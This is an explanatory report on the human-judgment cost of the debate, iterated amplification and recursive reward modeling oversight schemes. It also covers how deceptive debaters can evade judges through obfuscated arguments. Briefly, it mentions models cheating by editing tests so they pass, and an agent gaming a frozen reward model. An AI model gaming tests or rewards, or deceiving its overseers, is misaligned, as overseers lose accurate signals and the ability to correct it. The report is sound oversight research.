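# How Many Human Judgments Debate, Iterated Amplification and Recursive Reward Modeling Need per Training Signal

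## What is being counted, and in what units?

Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are proposals for training AI systems on tasks that a person cannot judge unaided. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published all three in 2018. Each keeps people in the training process and uses AI systems to extend what they can check, an aim called scalable oversight.

A common claim is that debate needs one human judgment per transcript, the written record of a debate, while iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling need many for every tree of subtasks. The claim goes back to the founding paper on debate, *AI safety via debate* (2018), where Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote that feedback in debate concerns the whole game and feedback in amplification comes at each step. The researcher Beth Barnes made the related point on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one path down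 the tree lets a judge verify properties of the whole tree.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that people are slow and expensive compared with computers, which makes human time a constraint. But "one judgment" can mean a two-minute check or an afternoon of reading, so the claim is hard to test until the unit is fixed.

### Why a person has to supply the signal

A *training signal* is one label, score or target answer from which a model learns. A program can generate it for a game of Go, and a person can provide it for labeling images or driving well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither is possible, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system. No single person can understand enough of such a task to judge the work, and waiting to see how a transit system turns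 out would take about ten years for each data point.

Automatic checks now cover a good deal of mathematics and programming. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) counts numerical answers, machine-checkable proofs and automated tests among the main drivers of recent AI progress. Its example of a task that such checks do not cover is a research project in quantitative social science. The brief leaves many choices open and some requirements unstated. For example, the analyst should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write the paper around the most surprising one, but no test suite catches this. Even in programming, models sometimes cheat by editing the tests so that they always pass.

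In this report, a *human judgment* is any single answer or decision that a person supplies during training.

The running example is a 100-page report, written by an AI system, on the effectiveness of quantitative easing (large-scale bond purchases by central banks). Irving and colleagues mention such a document as an answer too long to show a judge in full. The developer wants one training signal, and an economist could spend days reading the report and checking its sources. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, considered the same situation with a long legal contract and concluded that having an expert read all of it for every label would cost far too much.

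### How each scheme would judge the report

In debate, two AI systems argue about the report in front of a human judge. One might defend the report's main conclusion while the other attacks it. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and can reveal small parts of the report as evidence. The dispute may narrow from the conclusion to a chapter, then a table, then one number in that table. The judge reads the transcript and gives a *verdict*, a decision on which side won. Because the game is zero-sum, the verdict rewards one system and penalizes the other.

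In iterated amplification, a person answers a question with help from the current model. To judge whether the report is sound, the economist asks the model a subquestion (is the estimated effect on bond yields right?), gets an answer, asks another, and writes an overall answer after a fixed number of subquestions. Each step at which a person poses a subquestion or combines subanswers is a *human call*. Developers then train a model to give directly the answers that this slower process produced, which is called *distillation*. The distilled model is the helper in the next round, so the economist can take on harder questions. To save the economist's time, developers can also train a *human predictor*, a model that imitates the person's steps.

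In ordinary reward modeling, a user gives feedback on outputs, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and an agent learns to earn high predicted scores. Recursive reward modeling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, repeats this process in stages, with agents from earlier stages helping the user evaluate the next one. In one of their examples, the user evaluates an AI-written research paper with help from another agent, which reviews whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the text reflects the results. The user gives feedback both on the review and, with its help, on the paper.

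All three schemes use a *decomposition tree*, which splits a task into subtasks, and splits those again, until a person can handle each piece. The *branching factor* is the number of subtasks each task splits into, and the *depth* is the number of levels of splitting. A report based on five chapters, each based on five claims, gives a tree with branching factor 5, depth 2 and 25 pieces at the bottom. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, treats the full version, with a judge at every bottom piece, as a computation too large to be practical, which debate is meant to speed up.

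*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes a debate as following a path down the tree of questions, from the top question to the bottom, while a training step in amplification covers one question and the subquestions directly beneath it.

The claim as people usually state it counts judgments per transcript for debate but per tree for iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, so the counts aren't comparable. In the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues built, each round of training covers a single level of splitting. One target answer therefore comes from one question and its subquestions, and the person never works through the whole tree to produce it. A fair comparison has to count judgments per training signal in every scheme.

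### Four units that pass for one judgment

Fixing the denominator leaves the numerator, and here writers run together at least four things.

Each debate counts as one verdict, but the amount the judge has to review varies. Under the 2018 rules, the judge sees everything the debaters said. Later protocols can require much less. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems arguing over a large software change until the dispute narrows to which version of a library runs in production. The judge looks that up without having to understand the rest of the change.

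A human call is a smaller unit than a transcript. Each transcript that Christiano and colleagues collected contains a question, a fixed number k of subquestions with their answers, and a final answer. The person makes k + 1 decisions per transcript, and each decision is one human call. With five subquestions, the same work counts as one transcript or six human calls.

In the theory of debate, an *oracle query* is one question put to human judgment, which is treated as a black box. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The debaters disagree over whether one study has a clear methodological flaw, and only that question goes to human raters. The debaters also query the oracle, but during training they predict what a person would say instead of asking one. Only the verifier's queries reach real people, so only those add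 to the human workload. The black box answers in a single step, however long a rater would have to think, so a bound on the number of queries does not limit the time raters spend.

The smallest unit is a bit read from a transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits a verifier must inspect to decide a debate correctly, and puts it at around 20 for an input of a million bits. In one of the paper's protocols, a debater writes out every step of a computation, the opponent points to an alleged error, and the verifier checks only that step. For a computation of about a million steps, the verifier reads 20 bits to locate the disputed step and 3 more for its claimed result and two inputs.

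Nearly everything counted therefore just identifies where the disputed step is. In the report, that would be "table 7, row 3", which an economist can read at a glance without judging anything. The paper presents the count as a measure of human effort, but I think that holds only where the disputed step is as mechanical as a logic gate, not where someone must decide whether a modeling assumption is reasonable. The paper also leaves open how questions about human values would change the count.

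The table puts rough times on the four units for the report. The minutes are assumptions, chosen only to show the spread.

| Unit | What the economist does | Assumed minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | Reads a ten-page debate transcript and picks the winner | 30 |
| Human call | Reads the subanswers so far, then poses the next subquestion or writes the overall answer | 5 |
| Oracle query | Decides whether one cited study supports one sentence | 3 |
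| Bit | Reads one binary digit of a pointer | 1/60 |

On these numbers, a verdict takes 1,800 times as long as a bit. A planner who mistook "20 queries" for 20 verdicts would set aside ten hours for 20 seconds of reading. The units can also coincide, as in Li and colleagues' protocol. The human judge there evaluates only the last sub-claim the debaters reach, so the verdict in a single run of the debate is one oracle query, and on these numbers would take 3 minutes instead of 30.

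### From counts to hours

An *expert-hour* is one hour of work by a person qualified to make the judgment. If people judge every signal, the cost is

**hours = N × J × t / 60**

where N is the number of training signals, J the number of human judgments per signal, and t the average minutes per judgment. The claim about debate is a claim about J alone. With the assumed times, one verdict on a full debate (J = 1, t = 30) costs half an hour, and so does an amplification transcript with five subquestions and a final answer (J = 6, t = 5). Debate could have the lowest possible J and save nobody any time.

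In practice developers would rarely want people to judge every signal. Irving and colleagues already expected a model to judge most debates, on the grounds that human time is expensive and that judging is easier than debating. Such a model is a *learned judge*: it gives verdicts or scores in place of a person, whether its developers trained it on human judgments or only prompted it. The reward model in recursive reward modeling fits the definition, and the human predictor plays a similar part in amplification. With a stand-in of this sort, the cost becomes

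**hours = (M + A) × t / 60**

where M is the number of human judgments collected to train the stand-in and A the number of later human checks on it, for instance showing the same debate to the model and to a person and comparing their verdicts. For a judge that developers only prompt, M is zero and the checks make up the whole bill.

J has dropped out because M and A count judgments directly. N has dropped out too, because once the learned judge is trained, running ten times as many debates takes more computing but no more expert time. M can be far smaller than N. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples to master five tasks, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls per task to a hand-written algorithm that supplied decompositions in place of a person. The tasks were toy problems, such as finding the shortest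 path through a graph, and they expect much larger numbers on realistic tasks. I therefore take the result as evidence about the possible gap between M and N, but not as a guide to how large M would be for the report.

N drops out only if M and A stay fixed, and there are reasons to expect they won't. As the helper model in amplification improves, people respond to new kinds of subanswers, so the model that predicts their responses needs new human calls throughout training. Reward models also need new human data during training. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model, and the predicted score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Their remedy is to keep collecting human feedback while the agent learns, which makes M larger in a longer run. A can grow in direct proportion to N. If the developer has people check 1%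 of all signals, a run with a million signals needs 10,000 checks, however many human judgments went into training the judge.

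## Why is debate said to need one human judgment per transcript?

In the cost formula, debate's supposed advantage is J = 1, or one human judgment per training signal. The number comes from the rules of the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Both debaters first answer the same question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making statements, and the person judges the debate only once, at the end.

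The judge's instructions can be as short as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped after Bob's first answer would pick Bali without knowing about the passport problem, and one who stopped after Alice's reply would pick Alaska without knowing about the faster service. So the debate continues until one side sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge's preference may change along the way, but only the final decision is used to train the debaters.

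Many considerations never come up in the debate, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

### Why one path can be evidence about the whole tree

The full case for a destination is a tree of every point, every reply to it, and every reply to those replies. A debate follows one path through this tree. If there are ten possible statements at each of six turns, the judge sees only one of the tree's million endings.

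One judgment can be enough because the debaters choose which branch of the tree to follow. At each turn Bob picks the reply that hurts Alice most, so if a different branch had a better reply, he would have taken it. If both play perfectly, a single debate has the same winner that a search of the entire tree would find. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best first move depends on all possible continuations, but one game between strong players is evidence about which move is best. An amateur who could not evaluate any of the moves can still count the final score.

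Beth Barnes described the same idea on AXRP as a search. One debater has a tree of supporting claims in mind, and the other searches it for a flawed claim. If a capable opponent searches the tree and settles on a claim that turns out to be sound, the judge has reason to trust the rest. Barnes added that a win means little if the opponent failed to raise the relevant criticisms.

Barnes also counted the people needed in practice. If researchers want people to act out a tree of 30 questions without anyone seeing the whole tree, they need 30 people, while a debate over the same tree needs two debaters and a judge.

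Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, gives a more formal version. In this version, a fast algorithm H replaces the judge and either accepts or rejects. Alice wins a two-move debate if there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H accepts. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition, but H still runs only once, at the end. With perfect play and enough turns, the debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time.

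Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, each arguing for a digit announced in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the liar could change its claimed digit along the way, because the honest debater then had more possible arguments to rebut. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, so their play was close to optimal, but the judge still got about one image in nine wrong even when the liar had to commit to a digit.

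### Counting primes with one test

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^20, which is 1,048,576. The correct answer is 82,025, and Alice claims 82,026.

Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If she gives the true figure, 43,390, her total implies 38,636 primes in the upper half, one too many. She could move the error to the lower half by claiming 43,391 there, but she can't remove it, because the two counts must add up to her total. Bob picks the half with the wrong count. Alice then splits that half the same way, and Bob picks again.

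After ten halvings, 1,024 numbers remain. After 20, one remains, and Alice's count for it is wrong. The judge tests whether that number is prime. Before that, the judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up.

If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply. Whichever half he picked, her count would have been correct, down to the last number.

At the three minutes per oracle query assumed earlier, people would need about 52,000 hours to test every number. The debate needs 20 rounds of simple addition and one test. Doubling the range adds one round, so a range of about a billion takes 30 rounds.

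Bob's work grows much faster, because he has to count primes himself to know which half is wrong. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers. That is about a thousand here, but about 2^100 for 200-bit numbers, far more than any computer could perform. Their theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so this limit doesn't apply in it.

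The same procedure works for other totals and for averages. If the report on quantitative easing gives an average computed from a million bond trades, the debaters can halve the data set 20 times to reach a single trade they disagree about. The judge has to understand how they define each subset, which is easy if they divide the trades by date and harder if they use a category like "trades affected by the announcement".

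### Where the 2018 paper already asks for more

Some versions of debate need more than one human judgment per task. If an AI system acts in an environment, for instance by controlling a robot, each action depends on the result of the last one, and Irving and colleagues say this takes one debate per action. A task with 200 actions therefore needs 200 judgments, and a developer who planned for one per task would have far too few. J is still 1 if each action counts as its own training signal.

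Turn order can also add to the judge's time, since speaking first may help or hurt a debater. One remedy is to hold two debates with the order reversed and ask the judge which side did better overall. The judge still gives one verdict but has twice as much to read, so J stays at 1 while t doubles from the 30 minutes assumed earlier to an hour. Letting both debaters move at the same time would avoid the extra reading, though it may make the game harder to learn.

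The paper also describes a variant that uses a new pair of agents at every step, so that no agent has to defend an earlier agent's mistake. The judge then has to pick a winner from each pair, so a ten-step debate takes ten judgments. These judgments are also harder. For example, an amateur can see who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes.

### The count as a theorem

The 2018 theory shows which problems a debate can settle, but it does not count human judgments separately from the judge's other work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues added that count in their 2023 paper on *doubly-efficient debate*. The method is called doubly efficient because the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem directly would take, and the verifier, the procedure that decides the winner, needs far less.

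Their definition tracks the debaters' running time, the verifier's running time, and the number q of oracle queries the verifier makes. Only the verifier's queries go to people, so training requires exactly q human judgments per debate.

The definition requires q to grow more slowly than the size of the input. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the version for noisy human judgment in those terms. For a deterministic judge, who always gives the same answer to the same question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved the stronger result that q stays constant however long the computation is.

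In their protocols for this case, the constant is one. The debate narrows the dispute to a single step of the work. If that step is mechanical, such as copying a figure from one table to another, the verifier can check it without asking anyone. If it calls for judgment, the verifier makes one oracle query. In the theory, then, "one human judgment per transcript" is an upper limit on oracle queries, and some transcripts need none. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the same research, gives the limit as "at most one query". Checking the work without a debate could take a human judgment at every step.

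The count also covers only training. When people later use the trained system, the two debaters still run the protocol, but no human judges the debate. The first debater's answer stands unless the second points out a flaw. Irving and colleagues had proposed going further and having the trained system state its answer without a debate.

The first of the 2023 protocols works like the prime example. Debater A describes the state of the computation at its midpoint, B says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. A computation of a million steps again takes 20 rounds. But the verifier has to check every midpoint description. If each one filled ten pages, the verifier would have 200 pages to check before making its single query.

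### Cross-examination

*Cross-examination*, which came out of experiments with human debaters, removes most of that reading. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described debates at OpenAI over tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by using a vague term and deciding later what they had meant by it.

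The team's remedy was to let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which has not seen how the argument continued. This is easy with a language model because the developer can remove the later messages from its input. A liar must then either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest side something definite to attack, or risk giving inconsistent answers. The questioning takes up none of the judge's time because it happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote.

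Brown-Cohen and colleagues included this in their 2023 definition and also let the verifier read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it. In their protocol, A writes out all the work, B points to one step it says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step and the earlier results it depends on.

This works because a wrong conclusion can't follow from steps that are all correct. If A's answer is false, B can find a faulty step by doing the work itself. If every step is correct, any objection B raises will fail the check.

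For the report on quantitative easing, A would write out which studies it considered, why it kept or dropped each one, what figure it took from each, and how it combined the figures. This could run to thousands of pages. B might object that A kept a study that does not separate the effect of bond purchases from that of an interest-rate cut in the same week. The economist reads only the relevant passage and decides whether the objection holds.

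The protocol also covers cases in which nobody gave A a method to follow. A first proposes a plan and justifies it, and B can attack the plan and the justification along with the rest of A's work. With a deterministic judge, the number of human judgments stays constant, provided people could have checked the entire argument themselves given enough time.

Irving and colleagues had discussed a similar case in 2018. In it, a proof runs to thousands of pages in a field the judge has never studied, and Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. By calling it the first mistake, she accepts everything before it, so she can't claim an earlier mistake when Bob defends the lemma. The dispute can then narrow to a single inference about objects the judge doesn't recognize. A judge can often check such an inference by its form alone, just as anyone can see that "all A are B, and this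 is an A, so this is a B" is valid without knowing what A and B are. Irving and colleagues concede that this will leave readers uneasy, since a step could look valid and still hide a flaw.

### From one judgment to 23 bits

Brown-Cohen and colleagues pushed the counting further in February 2026 with debate query complexity, which counts bits read instead of judgments. They model the task as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two inputs, and prove that

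**bits read ≤ log2(number of gates) + 3**

For a circuit with 2^20 (about a million) gates, this gives the 23 bits counted earlier, 20 to locate the disputed gate and 3 to check it. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit. The protocol is again cross-examination.

They compare this with a protocol closer to the original path through the tree, in which the debaters start at the final output and move down one gate at a time until they reach an input. The verifier reads the whole path, which takes one bit more than the circuit's depth. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, that is 1,001 bits, compared with 23 with cross-examination. Reading one path already takes little work compared with reading the tree, and reading one step of a fully written argument can take much less.

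A matching lower limit applies when the right answer depends on every one of n input bits. The verifier must then read at least log2(n) of them. For example, 19 bits are too few for an input of 1,048,576 bits. Even if the verifier chooses each bit based on the ones before, it can reach at most 524,287 different positions across all possible runs. About half the input bits can therefore never affect its decision, although changing one of them can change the right answer. Letting the verifier choose positions at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers the limit by only three bits.

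The upper limit depends on the number of gates, so the paper slightly overstates its result when it presents its figure of around 20 bits as holding however complex the problem is. A circuit with 2^40 gates, for example, has a limit of 43 bits. Both numbers are so small that the difference hardly matters for planning.

More importantly, the number of bits a judge reads doesn't measure how long the judge spends working. In ordinary text, 23 bits is less than three characters. Under the debate rules that Barnes and colleagues settled on, each debater could write 250 characters of argument and 250 of objections, so one round could contain 1,000 characters, or about 8,000 bits. The final round decides the debate, but their judges might still have to read the earlier rounds to understand the last claims.

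Working out what a sentence means also takes time. If a debater writes "the estimate already controls for expectations", the judge has to find out which estimate and which expectations the debater means before deciding whether the claim is true. Barnes and colleagues therefore aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In earlier, less structured debates, capable and motivated judges could not reliably pick the right answer even after about an hour.

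### What one judgment takes for granted

All of these results assume that the judge's answer is correct. In the 2018 theory, judges have limited ability but make no errors. If a real judge makes a mistake, there is no second judgment of the transcript to correct it.

Because a debate follows a single path, it also risks resting on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Suppose the economist judging the debate firmly believes that bond purchases can't lower long-term interest rates. If both debaters assume that the purchases can, neither has a reason to argue the point, and the verdict may reflect the economist's prior belief instead of the debate.

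The judge also has to accept that refuting one claim can decide the whole debate, whereas in competitive debating between people, a speaker loses points for leaving some of the opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might side with a debater who made one moving argument and one false one. The rule is harder still to apply to evidence that builds up from many weak sources. One debater can summarize all the evidence and let the other attack any part, which works well when the parts add up, as the primes do. Irving and colleagues leave open whether this works when the parts combine in more complicated ways, as dozens of imperfect studies probably do in an economist's overall view of quantitative easing.

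The argument also assumes optimal play. The judge can learn about the tree from the path only if each debater would have found a better branch had there been one. Training could fail to produce debaters this skilled, or they could later lose the skill. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. During that time, even a careful judge could give the liar the win, which would reward the lie.

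Finally, the honest side has to be able to find the flaw. In the prime example Bob must know which half is wrong, and in cross-examination B must know which step to point to. Li and colleagues observe that finding a flawed subclaim can take far more computing than producing the subclaims did. If each claim splits into q subclaims and the tree has d levels, doubly-efficient debate can settle the question with one human judgment, but the computing time still grows as q^d, which they call infeasible in most cases. With 99 subclaims per claim and four levels, the debaters have about 96 million pieces to work through. If they skip most of those pieces to save time, B may know that the argument is wrong somewhere without knowing where. B then has to guess which piece to show the judge, and if the judge finds that piece sound, that is little evidence about the rest.

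## When does a debate need more than one human judgment?

The limit of one oracle query per debate and the 23-bit limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved for a million-gate circuit both depend on two assumptions. People must always give the same answer to the same question, and the honest debater must be able to find the step worth asking about. But economists disagree, and real debaters have limited computing power. Without these assumptions, a debate requires more human answers or more computing by the debaters.

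### When people disagree

Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, and three quarters of qualified raters would say it does. One rater's answer doesn't settle much, since another might say the opposite. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) deal with this by having debater A forecast human answers as probabilities.

The debate goes through the task one step at a time. At each step that calls for judgment, A states the probability that a person would answer yes. The debaters then use a random number to turn this probability into a yes or no, so the task can continue. To get the random number, each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other can't influence the result.

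If B thinks a forecast is wrong, B stops the debate there and the judge polls people on that one question. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to the forecast. If B never stops the debate, A's final answer stands without a poll.

In the caffeine review, A might leave out a study and forecast that 75% of people would call it clearly flawed. B objects, so human raters judge whether the study is clearly flawed. A wins if about 75% of them say it is but loses if 95% do, even though nearly everyone then agrees with leaving the study out.

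The forecasts have to be accurate because small errors can add up over many steps. A number K measures how much they can add up. A task is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the chance of a yes by at most one percentage point on every question changes the chance of a yes at the end by at most K points. K is 1 if the task is to ask one question and report the answer, and about 100 if the task is to say yes only when all of 100 questions get a yes. In the second task, if the chance of a yes on each question falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of a yes at the end falls to about 90%.

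Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgments is of order K², however many steps the task has. It grows with the square of K because the judge has to measure the share of yes answers in a poll K times more precisely, which takes K² times as many answers. In the worst case, K is as large as the number of steps, and the poll needs more judgments than asking a person about every step. Debate reduces the number of judgments only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. For a task with a million steps, K has to be well below 1,000.

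Their proof also gives an actual number of answers for the poll:

**answers = 192 × (150K)² × ln 100**

For K = 1, this is about 20 million answers to a single question, or about a million hours of human time at three minutes per answer. For K = 10, it is 2 billion answers.

This figure is not a realistic budget, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to keep the constant in their proof small. With K = 1, the judge checks A's forecast to within a sixth of a percentage point, and the proof uses a loose bound on polling error. A standard polling formula gives about 1.5 million answers for the same precision when the true share is 75%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked version of the proof, with different constants. A developer who only needs to tell 75% from 95% could poll 100 people in five hours, but the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply.

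The developer pays for a poll only when B disputes a step that calls for judgment.

Even with 20 million answers, the theorem guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, mostly because it covers tasks where following the instructions perfectly gives the right answer only slightly more than two times in three. Developers could raise 60% to 95% by repeating the debate about 65 times and taking the majority result, but each repeat with a disputed judgment needs its own poll.

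The debaters do far more work than the people. For a task with a million steps and K = 1, an honest debater in the proof draws about 80 million samples at every step that requires judgment. These samples are the model's own predictions of what people would say, so they require computation but no human time.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In the 2023 protocols, A writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, which lets B find a false step. Writing out every step can make the argument extremely long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI system that can solve a problem in far fewer steps than it would need to justify the answer to a person.

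Suppose the system needs 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000, so the full argument has a million steps. If B knows which of the original steps is wrong, A has to expand only that one, and the debate covers about 2,000 steps. Otherwise, B has to work through all million.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters can create this situation on purpose. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The dishonest debater gives a long argument with very few false steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the mistake is.

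A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above X. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater has no known way to tell which one to attack. A debater who always could would be able to keep narrowing the range until it contained a single factor, and no known method can factor numbers of this size in a reasonable time.

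Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. Their debates between people worried them more because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

In their rough description, the liar picks a subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, and repeats this many times. In the end, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

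The judge has trouble telling an obfuscated argument from an honest one because almost every step the judge checks in it is correct, and in an honest argument all of them are. Barnes and Christiano partly expanded two honest arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 claims with less than half the tree filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

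If one claim in 1,000 is false and B has to guess which one, the judge will see the false claim in about one debate in 1,000. Barnes and Christiano note that a developer with enough computing power to check that many claims could skip the debate. Both sides could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a person could check every claim.

They concluded that developers can trust an argument only if random checks would reveal any problem in it. This holds when the argument is short or when it would take many errors to overturn the conclusion.

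*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on arguments of this second kind. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, so he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues with that subclaim. She gains points if Bob's later estimates differ from his earlier ones in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the opposite direction. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's next estimate.

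Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which one is false. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides another error in the same way in the next round, he is off by at most one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains almost nothing by lying.

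Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, there are estimates that she can't tell from the truth on average and that Bob can compute with a limited number of calls to Alice's own abilities. But that limit includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and more than 10^89 for 99, so the splits have to be small. The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find the estimates, because its procedure needs the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds the estimates.

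In the paper's version, a simple rule checks whether Bob's estimates fit together, and only the last round can need a human judgment. That round doesn't need one if Alice says Bob's final estimate is about right, because she then scores zero for the round whatever a person would say. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the method by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), a judge checks the estimates in every round. If the judge is a person, a five-round debate takes five human judgments.

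The method also requires Alice to have a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For example, ρ is 99 if 99 subclaims all have to be true. A July 2026 revision of the paper introduced this definition because the earlier one had led to an error in the main theorem. Alice can lose even when she is right if the only arguments she can find are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol still doesn't reward lies.

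The need for stable arguments is a serious restriction, though. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that the method doesn't solve the 2020 examples and that it excludes proofs in which every step has to be correct. Irving agreed with Barnes that the result shouldn't change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. It is still an open question whether most important questions have stable arguments.

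Stability also affects how many debates a developer has to run. If Bob picks subclaims at random, he needs about q^d debates to catch one flaw, where d is the depth of the tree. With stable arguments, a useful training signal needs on the order of ρ^d debates, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

### When a few errors can change the answer

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which Bob doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. The debaters agree in advance on a rule for combining subclaims. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one.

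In their example, Alice claims that a modeling assumption is justified, and the debaters have agreed to accept it if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If most papers don't support it, then at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which of these claims are false, he has about a one in four chance of finding one by picking from the 66 at random.

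Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One mistake is enough to reverse the majority, so if Bob checks one of the 50 at random, he may have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. He would have to check all 50 to be sure that Alice is right.

*Fractional block sensitivity* (ρ) measures this difference. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to reverse the majority, so each supporting paper needs a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, a single error reverses the majority, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever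 the conclusion is false.

The developer sets the highest ρ allowed. With a limit of 4, Alice can argue from 66 papers but not from 50, even if exactly 50 papers support the assumption. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable for questions that depend on imprecise human judgment, but the protocol can't confirm a true answer when the evidence is this close.

If Alice's original claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of the tree of moving to another false claim, so he has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of still having one after d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. Splitting every claim into 99 subclaims over three levels gives 99³ = 970,299 subclaims at the bottom, which is also the value of ρ^d if all 99 have to be true at each level. If only a bare majority of 50 has to be true at each level, ρ^d is 125,000.

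One run with a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie isn't enough. Li and colleagues repeat the protocol on the order of ρ^d log n times, where n is the question's length in bits, which makes the chance of missing a lie very small. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), it takes 191 runs to catch a lie with 95% probability and 293 with 99%. Honest Alice wins every run, so the repeats don't put her at risk. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions.

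Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. For any way of checking the tree, there is a set of bottom-level answers that would reverse the conclusion but that the checker rarely looks at. A checker that looks at too few answers will usually miss the difference. If every split has a ρ of at least 4, the tree has three levels and no two bottom-level questions are the same, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 queries. In general, the minimum is of order ρ^d.

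### Checking a single system

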